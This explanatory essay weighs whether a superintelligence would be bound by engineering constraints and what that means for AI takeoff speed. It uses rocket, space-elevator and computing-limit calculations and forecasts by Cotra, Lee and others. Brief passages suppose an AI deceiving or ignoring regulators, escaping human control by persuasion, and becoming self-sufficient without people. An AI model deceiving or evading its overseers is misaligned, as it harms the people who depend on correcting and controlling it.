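# Would a superintelligence be bound by engineering constraints, and what does that imply for AI takeoff?

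## What is claimed about superintelligence and physical limits?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and some forecasts assume that it would remake the physical world within a few years of its arrival. Critics reply that even a superintelligence would face engineering constraints, which are limits on what anyone can build, or how fast, set by physical law, the properties of materials, available supplies, or the time a process takes. For example, a better motor design may reduce the copper needed per motor, but it cannot increase the amount of copper in the ground.

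The dispute bears mostly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how fast this happens. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that cognitive ability rises ever faster. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they can. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the expected result as systems beyond human comprehension and a period of extremely rapid technological growth.

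Those two results need not arrive together. Software can improve, at least for a while, on computers that already exist. An industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, needs ore, electricity and machine tools in every round of building. A physical bottleneck occurs when steps that need matter, energy, machines or experiments slow progress, however good the ideas are.

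Forecasters usually express speed as a growth rate or a doubling time. For a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. At 2% a year, roughly the long-run growth of output per person in rich economies such as the United States, the doubling time is about 35 years. At 30% a year, it is 2.3 years. Something that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year.

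People who expect AI to bring slow change and people who expect fast change both cite past growth rates, according to the published summary of *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025. Those who expect slow change point out that electricity, radio, computers and the internet never pushed growth much beyond 2% a year. Those who expect fast change answer that 2% is itself an anomaly. Growth in 3000 BC was about 0.1% a year, a doubling time of nearly 700 years, and it rose because more people produced more ideas, which supported more people. On this view, AI that makes more AI would restart this feedback loop and run it faster. The history shows that growth rates can change a great deal, but not how fast mines or power stations could multiply with machines in charge.

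### The claim and its two halves

One of the boldest forecasts comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, opens by quoting it (the essay gives Denain and Ho's own views, not necessarily Epoch's). Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies far faster than people could, including their own more powerful successors. A year or two into this process, she writes, they will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (proposed machines that build structures by placing atoms or molecules precisely).

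Cotra measures time from when the vast population of agents is already at work, not from when someone trains the first capable model. "Develop" could mean producing a finished design, a working prototype or a fleet, which require very different amounts of industry.

Denain and Ho split the argument in two. The first half is that once AIs do all the research on AI, they will improve very quickly and leave human experts far behind. Cotra and Piper made a similar argument earlier in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They estimated that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that such a workforce might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. More recently, Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, described a near future with billions of AI agents that outdo the best humans at almost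 everything and think much faster (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Denain and Ho find this half "quite plausible" and know of no bottleneck clearly strong enough to stop it.

The second half holds that enough such AIs could build almost anything within a couple of years, which amounts to saying that the world mainly lacks sufficiently capable workers. Denain and Ho are much less sure of this half. They point out that an atomic bomb is harder to make than an axe, whoever is making it. So unless AIs can do more or less anything, the time a technology takes to arrive must depend on how hard it is to make as well as on the intelligence applied to it. Forecasters have worked hard on estimating how capable the AIs might become but have hardly asked how difficult each invention would be.

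As a remedy, the Epoch AI essay proposes choosing a technology and defining it concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. The analyst then specifies how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and estimates the time or resources they would need. The method adds explicit assumptions about AI to exploratory engineering, which works out plausible routes to machines that nobody can yet build. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robot labour might double in weeks.

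Denain and Ho consider AIs weaker than a superintelligence to get around the objection that nobody can model a mind far better than their own. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed by a route that no expert would find. The two sides would then at least know which extra ability they are arguing about.

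### Three readings of the claim

How best to reply to Cotra depends on how one reads her claims about physics. Hardly anyone defends the most extreme reading, that a sufficiently intelligent system could break physical law, and Cotra does not. Her spacecraft travel close to the speed of light but do not exceed it. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes an AI population that multiplies until it approaches "hard physical limits", which she thinks would involve colonising space. For readers who believe space colonisation is impossible, she suggests the Earth's carrying capacity as the endpoint instead.

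A second reading is that the limits are real but superintelligence is exempt in practice, because they lie so far beyond present technology that a forecast for the next few decades can ignore them. Much of Cotra's post fits this reading. She expects AIs to get round "lesser forms of scarcity" by repeatedly finding new sources of power and raw materials. She also suggests that they might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

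Whether the limits are that distant depends on the project, and even on its size. A spacecraft travelling at 90% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 1.29 times its mass multiplied by the speed of light squared. For a one-tonne craft, this is 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, close to a fifth of all the primary energy humanity uses in a year, before any losses in the launch. For a one-gram craft, a one-gigawatt power station could in principle supply the energy in about 32 hours. A superintelligence may therefore be exempt from the limits in practice when launching a one-gram craft but not a one-tonne craft, and the term "near-light-speed spacecraft" covers both.

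On the remaining reading, physical limits allow the project but determine how long it takes. Cotra's view on this is fairly extreme. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the adoption of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the raw abilities exist, though she calls this an open research problem.

Her forecasts for the end of 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, show how short she thinks the physical step could be. She gave a 5% chance to AI that beats the world's leading expert in every domain at similar cost and speed. She gave a 2.5% chance to self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power plants and robots, could go on multiplying if every human died. She thinks AI would most likely have to reach roughly that expert-beating level on the way to self-sufficiency. If nearly all of the 2.5% depends on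 this, she was giving about even odds that such systems, if they appeared during the year, could also run their whole industrial base before it ended. They would start with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that manufacturers then produced, or with other available machinery.

One argument for such quick transitions generalises from computing. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* argues that with computers the hard part is solving a problem at all, and that volume and speed follow soon after, so a superintelligence could acquire the equivalent of a civilisation extremely quickly. This is a reasonable inference for minds that run on existing chips, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing. But the argument gives no reason to expect the same of physical infrastructure such as power stations, where the second costs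 about as much as the first.

### Arguments that miss each other

Because the readings differ, a good objection to one may not apply to the others. The blogger Expertium's 2025 essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* responds to one such objection, a comment on another blog arguing that intelligence "is not magic" and that a superintelligent AI would therefore do nothing very strange. Expertium agrees that no amount of intelligence overrides the fundamental laws of physics, but denies that the conclusion follows, because people call many things magic that physics allows and that some human has already done.

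Expertium gives five examples. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, has identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York, with the right number of windows and floors, on a nineteen-foot sheet after a twenty-minute helicopter flight. Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at chess while blindfolded. The drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran his business from prison. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by telephone.

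In the comments on *Intelligence Is Not Magic*, readers on the forum LessWrong criticised nearly all of these examples. The Rainbolt video is a selection of his best guesses, and he credits deliberate practice. Strong chess players already hold positions in their heads, so playing blindfolded is less of an added difficulty than it seems. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while associates brought in suitcases of cash for bribes, which suggests that he relied on money and connections more than intellect. Other readers defended the essay, arguing that one system with all these skills at once, in many copies, would be something new. One commenter disputed even the premise about physics, suspecting that the laws of thermodynamics might be an artefact of human models. That is about as close as anyone in the exchange came to claiming that a superintelligence would be literally exempt from physical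 laws, and the same commenter accepted that nothing can break the true laws, whatever they turn out to be.

The essay successfully rebuts the view that "nothing strange will happen". It gives much weaker support to the claim that a superintelligence would be exempt from engineering constraints in practice, and almost none to a claim about speed. Four of the feats consist of perceiving, remembering, calculating or persuading, and a remarkable memory for windows, for example, is very little evidence of how soon anyone could double the world's steel output. The Guzmán case does involve moving goods, but through an organisation that already existed. Expertium stresses the Guzmán and Voss examples because they bear on whether people could keep control of an AI, and they are some evidence on that question.

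Some objections about speed have little to do with physics. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits the pace of progress. The limit applies even to non-physical tasks such as booking travel, so showing that physics permits a faster system would not answer his objection.

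*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a better-matched exchange, in which Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives. But he also says that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", so he accepts most of the practical exemption claim and disagrees about the timing.

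Lee cites the sidewalk delivery robots of a company called Starship. He watched them at George Mason University six years before the conversation and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, but he suspects reliability, the labour of maintaining them and thin profit margins. The example is fair evidence about human firms but weaker evidence about Cotra's scenario, in which engineering talent is practically unlimited and demand for robots is enormous. His point about durability applies better to that scenario. If an elbow motor wears out after a week, somebody has to make another, and a large fleet of such robots would need a large industry just to keep them working.

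Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Whether it takes that long depends on how fast output doubles. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million a year requires a little over thirteen doublings. If output doubles every year, as in a hypothetical Cotra puts to him, that takes about thirteen years, which is within his range. If it doubles every three months, it takes three years and four months.

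Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots manufacturers ship over the next few years. Lee would look especially at the robots' cost and ease of repair, and Cotra at the quality of their hands. This evidence could settle much of their disagreement, but it would reveal little about the other route Cotra has in mind, in which superintelligent systems in a data centre direct laboratory work towards small self-replicating machines and never need a hundred million robots. Cotra says she and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than top humans could discover radically new technology.

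## Which limits can better design remove, and which can it not?

Lee's guess that enough smart AI would "figure something out" assumes that a solution exists. The main reason to doubt this comes from ordinary design work, where a machine has to meet several requirements at once, such as being light, strong, cheap and quick to make. Physics and materials link these properties, so beyond some point improving one makes another worse. A cleverer designer will find a better compromise than a human would, but can't remove the need for one. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will build a particular machine should therefore show that an acceptable compromise exists.

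This argument is correct but incomplete. It doesn't show how close today's machines are to the best possible compromise, and some of the constraints it assumes may be ones a designer can change. How much weight it deserves depends on what kind of limit is involved.

### Seven kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What more intelligence does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | A heat engine working between 600 °C and 20 °C can turn at most 66% of its heat into work | Leaves it. A better engine only gets closer to 66% |
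| Material properties | Copper melts at 1,085 °C | Leaves it for copper, but may find a substitute |
| Stocks of energy and equipment | The power stations and machine tools that exist today | Moves it, by using them better and by building more |
| Process time | Concrete takes days or weeks to harden | Moves it, down to a minimum that chemistry and heat flow set |
| Missing information | How a new alloy behaves after ten years under load | Moves it, by getting more out of each test |
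| Poor design | An engine that burns twice the fuel it needs | Removes it |
| Permission | A regulator refuses a new power line | Leaves the refusal, but may persuade the regulator or find another route |

Intelligence helps most when the limit comes from poor design. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard spent four years trying to drive rockets with separate powder explosions, with the charges fed in like rounds in a machine gun. Sloop (1978), in *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959*, describes such designs as mechanically difficult and heavy, and says Goddard finally gave them up for continuous burning and liquid fuels. A better designer might have seen the problem on paper and saved most of the four years.

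Better design can often shorten a process that seems to take a fixed time. The time heat takes to spread through a solid grows with the square of its thickness, so a part half as thick cools in a quarter of the time. A designer cannot change how well a given steel conducts heat, but can often make the part thinner. Designers have no similar way to speed up radioactive decay.

A shortage of equipment lasts until somebody builds more, and the first machine of a kind may help to build the second. A space elevator is a proposed cable from the ground into space that vehicles would climb. In IEEE Spectrum's *A Hoist to the Heavens*, an advocate of the idea estimates that a second elevator might cost as little as $3 billion and take as little as six months, because the research would already be done and the first elevator could lift the parts. These are an advocate's figures for something nobody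 has built, but the reasoning applies to many kinds of equipment.

Permission depends on what people decide. A superintelligence might persuade, pay, deceive or ignore them, but none of this would change what is physically possible.

### The trade-off frontier

A trade-off frontier is the set of designs in which improving one property always makes another worse. Most real designs fall short of it because the designer missed something or ran out of time. A better designer can improve several properties of such a design at once without making any worse. Once a design is on the frontier, making it stronger, for example, also makes it heavier or more expensive, and intelligence helps only in choosing which property to sacrifice.

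Every frontier also depends on the available materials and methods, so a new material or method can shift it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that trade-offs which constrain evolved brains need not constrain artificial ones (which have physical limits of their own). Similarly, an aircraft designer who moves from aluminium to carbon fibre can make a wing both lighter and stronger, but must then trade strength against weight within the new material.

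So the trade-offs in today's machines are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could build. We also need to know how far a design is from its frontier and how far the frontier could move. For reaching space, both are fairly easy to calculate.

### Rockets

A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass with it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out what follows from this:

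mass ratio = exp(speed gained / exhaust speed)

The mass ratio is the mass of the full rocket divided by its mass after it has burned its propellant (fuel plus oxidiser). It grows exponentially with the rocket's change in velocity, so each extra kilometre per second multiplies it by the same factor.

A satellite 400 km up travels at about 7.7 km/s, but a launch has to supply more than this. As Shortt (2017) explains, a rocket first climbs almost vertically to get above most of the air, and the propellant this burns adds little to its final speed. Overcoming air resistance takes a little more. A common round figure for the total is 9.4 km/s, which the online calculator *The Rocket Equation* also uses.

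Engines burning kerosene with liquid oxygen reach an exhaust speed of about 3.4 km/s in a vacuum, which gives a mass ratio of about 16. Hydrogen with liquid oxygen reaches about 4.4 km/s, which lowers the ratio to about 8.5. Propellant therefore makes up 94% of the kerosene rocket's mass at launch and 88% of the hydrogen rocket's. These figures don't depend much on the exact value of the 9.4 km/s requirement. For requirements from 9 to 10 km/s, the ratio would be between 14 and 19 for kerosene and between 7.7 and 9.7 for hydrogen. The astronaut Don Pettit gives similar figures in the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, where he says that a rocket ready for orbit is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% useful payload.

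An engine can't give its exhaust more energy than the propellant releases, which for hydrogen and oxygen is about 13.2 megajoules per kilogram. If all of that energy went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust speed would be 5.1 km/s and the mass ratio 6.3. Engineers have already reached 8.5, and even a superintelligence could not get the ratio below 6.3 by designing a better engine for this propellant.

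Hydrogen also illustrates the frontier. It gives the highest exhaust speed of any chemical fuel but, as Sloop points out, has the lowest density. For every tonne that reaches orbit (counting the empty rocket), the kerosene design needs about 15 tonnes of propellant, which fills 14.5 cubic metres. The hydrogen design needs 7.5 tonnes, which fills about 21 cubic metres. The bigger tanks add weight, and the hydrogen has to stay extremely cold.

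Better design can do more with the rocket's structure. Suppose that tanks and engines make up 8% of the mass of any stage. A single-stage kerosene rocket can bring only 6.3% of its launch mass to orbit, which is less than the mass of its tanks and engines, so it can't reach orbit even without a payload. If the designer splits it into two stages that each supply half the speed, and drops the first when it is empty, about 3.5% of the launch mass can be payload. Staging, an idea that dates back to at least the seventeenth century, makes orbit reachable even though the rocket equation still holds for each stage.

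The launch mass needed for a given payload rises steeply with speed, though. The New Horizons probe to Pluto weighed 478 kg, and Shortt puts the whole vehicle at about 570,000 kg at launch. The mass needed also depends on the planet. Pettit calculates in *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* that a hydrogen rocket that was 96% propellant could not escape a planet 50% larger than Earth. The exact size at which escape becomes impossible depends on the planet's density, and the 96% is his assumption about what engineers can build. Dropping stages would allow escape from somewhat larger planets, but the rocket would have to be far heavier.

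### The space elevator

The rocket equation applies only to vehicles that carry their own propellant. Vehicles on a space elevator would use outside power to climb a cable running from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up, where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth. Lifting one kilogram to geostationary orbit would still take 48.5 megajoules of energy, or about 13 kilowatt-hours, after allowing for the help from the Earth's rotation.

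The difficulty is that the cable has to hold itself up. Below geostationary height, every slice carries the weight of all the cable beneath it, so an efficient cable gets thicker as it rises. If the designer keeps the stress (force per unit area) the same all the way up, the thickening follows an exponential:

taper ratio = exp(48.5 MJ/kg × density / strength)

The taper ratio is the cable's cross-section at geostationary height divided by its cross-section at the ground. Its formula has the same form as the rocket equation. In each, the Earth fixes one number (9.4 km/s for the rocket, 48.5 MJ/kg for the cable), and the propellant or cable material determines the other. In SpaceRef's *The Space Elevator*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke compared using Kevlar for the cable to fuelling the Apollo missions with damp gunpowder. He added that even chewing gum would work in theory,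 though the cable would probably outweigh the universe.

Pugno (2007), in *Space elevator*, gives strengths and densities for steel, for Kevlar and for carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. Niu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous carbon nanotube fiber with an extremely high average specific strength*, report on a fibre that they made in kilometre lengths. The formula then gives:

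| Material | Strength divided by density (MJ/kg) | Taper ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steel at 5 GPa | 0.63 | about 10³³ |
| Kevlar at 3.6 GPa | 2.5 | about 270 million |
| Nanotube fibre of Niu and colleagues | 4.1 | about 140,000 |
| Hypothetical nanotube cable at 50 GPa | 38 | 3.5 |
| Ideal nanotube at 100 GPa | 77 | 1.9 |

(A gigapascal, or GPa, is a billion newtons per square metre.)

A steel space elevator cable with a cross-section of one square millimetre at the ground would have to be several times wider than the orbit of Neptune at geostationary height. The 50 GPa nanotube cable would have a cross-section of 3.5 square millimetres there. The limit practically rules out steel but is mild for strong nanotubes. Gravity is the same in both cases, so whether the elevator looks impossible depends on which materials are considered.

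Pugno calculates that an untapered cable with a density of 1,300 kg per cubic metre would have to withstand 63 GPa, which confirms the 48.5 figure. The 5 GPa assumed for steel is generous. At 2 GPa, still a high strength for steel, the taper ratio would be about 10⁸³.

The 50 GPa for nanotubes is more debatable. Pugno argues that nobody can make a cable of that size without defects, because the heat of manufacture leaves some atoms missing and, among roughly 10²⁹ atoms, some of the gaps will by chance lie side by side and form cracks. The largest crack sets the strength of the cable. A crack of m missing atoms divides the ideal strength by the square root of 1 + m, and Pugno expects the largest to have two to four. This gives between 58 and 45 GPa, and he takes the lower figure as the ceiling. He notes that this ceiling assumes thermal equilibrium, so a manufacturing process that repaired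 gaps as it went might exceed it. At 10 GPa, a strength that experimenters have measured in some individual nanotubes, the taper ratio would be about 600.

Even the good cable involves trade-offs. Loading it to only half of its 50 GPa strength, to leave a safety margin, would raise the taper ratio from 3.5 to about 12.

The larger obstacle is making the material in bulk. Single nanotubes are stronger than 100 GPa, but according to Nano Magazine's *New tricks help find the large-scale strength of nanofibers*, nearly all reported fibres reach only 0.5 to 8.8 GPa because they consist of short tubes full of defects and impurities. In 2018 a team at Tsinghua University made bundles of up to 15 nearly perfect tubes, several centimetres long, and evened out the tension so that the tubes shared the load. Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018) gives the bundles' strength as about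 43 GPa, while the Nano Magazine article gives it as over 80 GPa. The figures probably differ because one divides the load by the whole cross-section and the other by the area of the carbon walls alone. Either figure gives a taper ratio of about 4 when used with a density calculated over the same area.

A strong enough material exists in centimetre lengths. The kilometre-long fibre that Niu and colleagues made is about eight times weaker for its weight, and because strength appears in an exponent, this raises the taper ratio from about 4 to 140,000. No known physical law prevents long fibres from being as strong for their weight as the short ones. A superintelligence could probably find a better process sooner than people will, but it would need furnaces and trial runs, and then a factory that could make tens of thousands of kilometres of cable.

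The destination matters here as well. Pugno thinks that existing materials might be enough for an elevator on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

### Surprises and new physics

One objection is that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would come up with, any more than a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves.

One reply starts from the laws that any builder has to obey. Suppose somebody asks a superintelligence to raise the world's output of paperclips. It will need metal, energy to turn the metal into wire, and a way to deliver the paperclips. It will presumably choose a cheap metal, buy good machines, and put its factories near ore and power. A human manager would recognise nearly all of this, even if the superintelligence did it much better.

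The example is persuasive partly because paperclips are so simple that there is little left to discover about making them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, arrived at many of the openings that people had played for centuries. In go, which has far more possible positions, programs have overturned much of what professionals believed. Bending wire is probably more like chess in this respect, and designing new molecules more like go.

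But a forecaster can often set bounds on a design without predicting it. The beginner can't predict where the grandmaster's bishop will go, but knows it will stay on squares of one colour. Similarly, any single-stage hydrogen–oxygen rocket that has to supply 9.4 km/s needs a mass ratio of at least 6.3, even if no human would ever think of its design.

The known laws of physics may be wrong in places, and a superintelligence might find new ones, but it would be very surprising if a discovery overturned the conservation of energy or doubled the strength of a carbon bond. When a new theory replaces an old one, it normally reproduces the old results wherever experiments had already confirmed them. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, because relativity gives practically the same answers at the speeds of lorries.

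New physics can, however, give engineers more to work with. In 1890, an engineer estimating the most energy a kilogram of fuel could yield would have relied on chemistry and arrived at perhaps 13 megajoules, for a mix of hydrogen and oxygen. Fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 75 million megajoules. Fission obeys the conservation of energy, but the engineer's limit would have been too low by a factor of more than five million.

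This is a real example in support of the objection, and the best one I. J. Good's successors could cite. It gives a reason to treat limits that rest on a list of known fuels or materials as provisional, but much less reason to doubt limits that follow from well-tested general laws. Physicists have examined ordinary matter far more thoroughly since 1890, so another surprise of that size seems less likely, though nobody can reliably estimate the probability. The mere possibility of new physics also gives no reason to expect a discovery within two years rather than two hundred.

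### The record of exploratory engineering

If known laws constrain future machines, people should sometimes have been able to work out such machines before anyone could build them. Denain and Ho give two examples in the Epoch AI essay. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky argued that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Clarke was about 19 years early in proposing that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to make their point, and that the record might look far worse if all the failures were visible. They also say that reasoning from known laws can show that a plausible route to a technology exists, but not when anyone will take it.

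Sloop reports that Tsiolkovsky calculated an exhaust speed of 5.7 km/s for hydrogen and oxygen, about 30% more than real engines achieve. He started from 16 megajoules per kilogram, roughly the heat released when the two gases form liquid water, but a rocket's exhaust leaves as steam and keeps some of that heat. He favoured a mass ratio of 5, which on his figures gave 9.2 km/s. With a modern hydrogen engine it gives 7.1 km/s, too little for orbit. His conclusion still holds despite the error because a rocket can carry more propellant or drop its empty stages.

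Tsiolkovsky was right about what physics allowed, but he misjudged which fuels engineers would be able to use. In 1903 he wrote that liquefying hydrogen posed no special problem. By the end of his life, however, he considered hydrogen unsuitable as a fuel because it has a low density and is difficult to store. The German V-2, the first rocket to reach space, burned alcohol, and no hydrogen-fuelled stage reached orbit until 1963. Tsiolkovsky also rejected solid propellants, partly because they held too little energy, but better propellants and staging have allowed rockets with only solid-fuelled stages to launch satellites since 1961.

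Nobody has yet built a space elevator. The American engineer Jerome Pearson published a detailed analysis of a tapered cable in 1975, well before the discovery of carbon nanotubes made a suitable material conceivable. In the 2000s the company LiftPort set 2010 as the launch date for an elevator and announced a nanotube factory, but it built neither. In 2014 a team at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, shelved its own design after finding that nobody had made a perfect nanotube strand longer than a metre. Pearson's physics still holds, so a superintelligence designing an elevator would face the same requirement for strength.

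## What limits the superintelligence's own thinking?

A superintelligence would be a machine that needs chips, electricity and cooling, so the physics that constrains the rockets and cables it designs would also constrain its own thinking. Physics determines how much a computer can do with a given amount of energy, how quickly the parts of a large computer can communicate, and how much heat it has to get rid of. If today's computers were already close to these limits, better hardware could add little to an intelligence explosion.

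### The energy cost of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. To erase a bit is to force a memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 into a known state, say 0. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy (a measure of disorder) falls. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

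minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999), a review of what physics allows very large computers to do, puts it at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times lower. On Earth, however, cooling a computer to that temperature would use at least as much energy as it saved.

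Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023; CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips). Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. An operation erases more than one bit, but even if it erased twenty, it would use more than ten million times the minimum energy. The efficiency of such chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so a chip from 2026 should be about three times as efficient, which hardly changes the comparison.

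Part of the gap comes from the extra energy needed to make bits reliable. Heat makes atoms and electrons jostle, so a bit held at the bare minimum energy would keep flipping by accident. Ho and colleagues think that preventing this takes 10 to 100 times more energy, which an ordinary transistor loses as heat each time it switches. Wires use even more. By their figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation, and fetching one from external memory takes over thirty times as much.

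Ho and colleagues estimated how far conventional chips could improve. They set a plausible range for each quantity that affects efficiency, such as the energy per switch, the number of switches per operation, the length of the wires and the voltage, and drew many random combinations from these ranges. The middle result was a chip about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. At the past rate of doubling, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. AI might find the necessary designs much sooner, but somebody would still have to build the factories.

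The estimate leaves out reversible computers, which would avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. In principle a computer can carry out any calculation this way, though it needs some extra time and memory. But Sandberg points out that correcting an error always erases something, because several wrong states have to become one right state. A machine that keeps taking in unpredictable information from outside must also erase some of it. Sandberg expects the remaining energy needs to be modest. The physicist David Wolpert is more sceptical. He told the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that today's statistical physicists regard the idea as a non-starter, according to its interview notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020).

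### Delay and heat in a large machine

A computer can also be made larger, but its signals can't travel faster than light. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one tick. Sandberg measures the delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the time one basic step takes. In a human brain, signals travel about 10 centimetres at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron's basic step lasts about a millisecond, so the ratio is around 1. For the whole internet, he assumes a much longer basic step and gets a ratio of about 3.

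A human mind reacts as a whole in about a tenth of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, so a humanlike mind could occupy a machine more than twice as wide as the Earth and still think at normal speed. To think a million times faster, it would have to fit in a machine 30 metres across. Sandberg's solution is one that brains already use. Small local parts do most of the work quickly, and larger, slower systems step in when needed. A huge machine could do the same, or it could run many separate minds that exchange messages.

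Heat is harder to deal with in a compact machine. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by four, so every square metre has to shed twice as much heat. For a ball in space that cools only by radiation:

largest radius = 3 × σ × T⁴ / P

σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴), T is the highest temperature the machine can stand and P is the heat it produces per cubic metre. Suppose it produces as much heat for its volume as a human brain, about 10 watts per litre. If it is made of silicon chips that have to stay below 100 °C, its radius can be only 33 centimetres. Sandberg thinks machinery built from molecules might survive to about 1,000 kelvin, which raises the radius to 17 metres and gives the ball the volume of about 20 million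 brains.

Sandberg notes, though, that a solid ball is the worst possible shape for cooling. Pipes can carry heat out to large radiators, and data centres already use moving air and water. Spreading the machine out makes it easier to cool but lengthens signal delays, a trade-off like those rocket designers face. Neither delay nor heat comes close to ruling out a machine that thinks far better than a person.

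### How much room is left?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organisation Forethought try to add up all the remaining room for improvement. They measure it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so a program that gets the same result with half the operations counts as much as twice the number of chips. They call the paper a rough research note and express limited confidence in it.

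They estimate that software could improve by about thirteen factors of ten. They assume that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning, and they extrapolate that training GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would take 10²⁹. They treat the difference as inefficiency, so software could improve by five factors of ten before it learns as efficiently as a brain. Software might then do better than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from better material, and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. In work he had yet to publish, Davidson estimated that this could add another four to twelve factors of ten. The total is nine to seventeen, with a midpoint of thirteen.

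For conventional chips, they use the 200-fold improvement from Ho and colleagues, or about two factors of ten. To see how far other kinds of chip could go, they use Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least eight bits, which they round up to ten to cover intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put today's chips at about 10¹³, which leaves a gap of six and a half factors of ten, though they report it as about six. This total includes the two factors from conventional chips.

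The figure for chip production starts with electricity. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's supply and that this share could rise a hundredfold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy available by about 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply the electricity for AI chips by 300,000, or about five factors of ten. Capturing all the light the Sun emits would add nine more.

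These estimates add up to thirteen factors of ten from software alone, nineteen with better chips as well, and twenty-four if the world also makes as many chips as solar power on Earth could run. If chips could run on the Sun's whole output, the total would be thirty-three.

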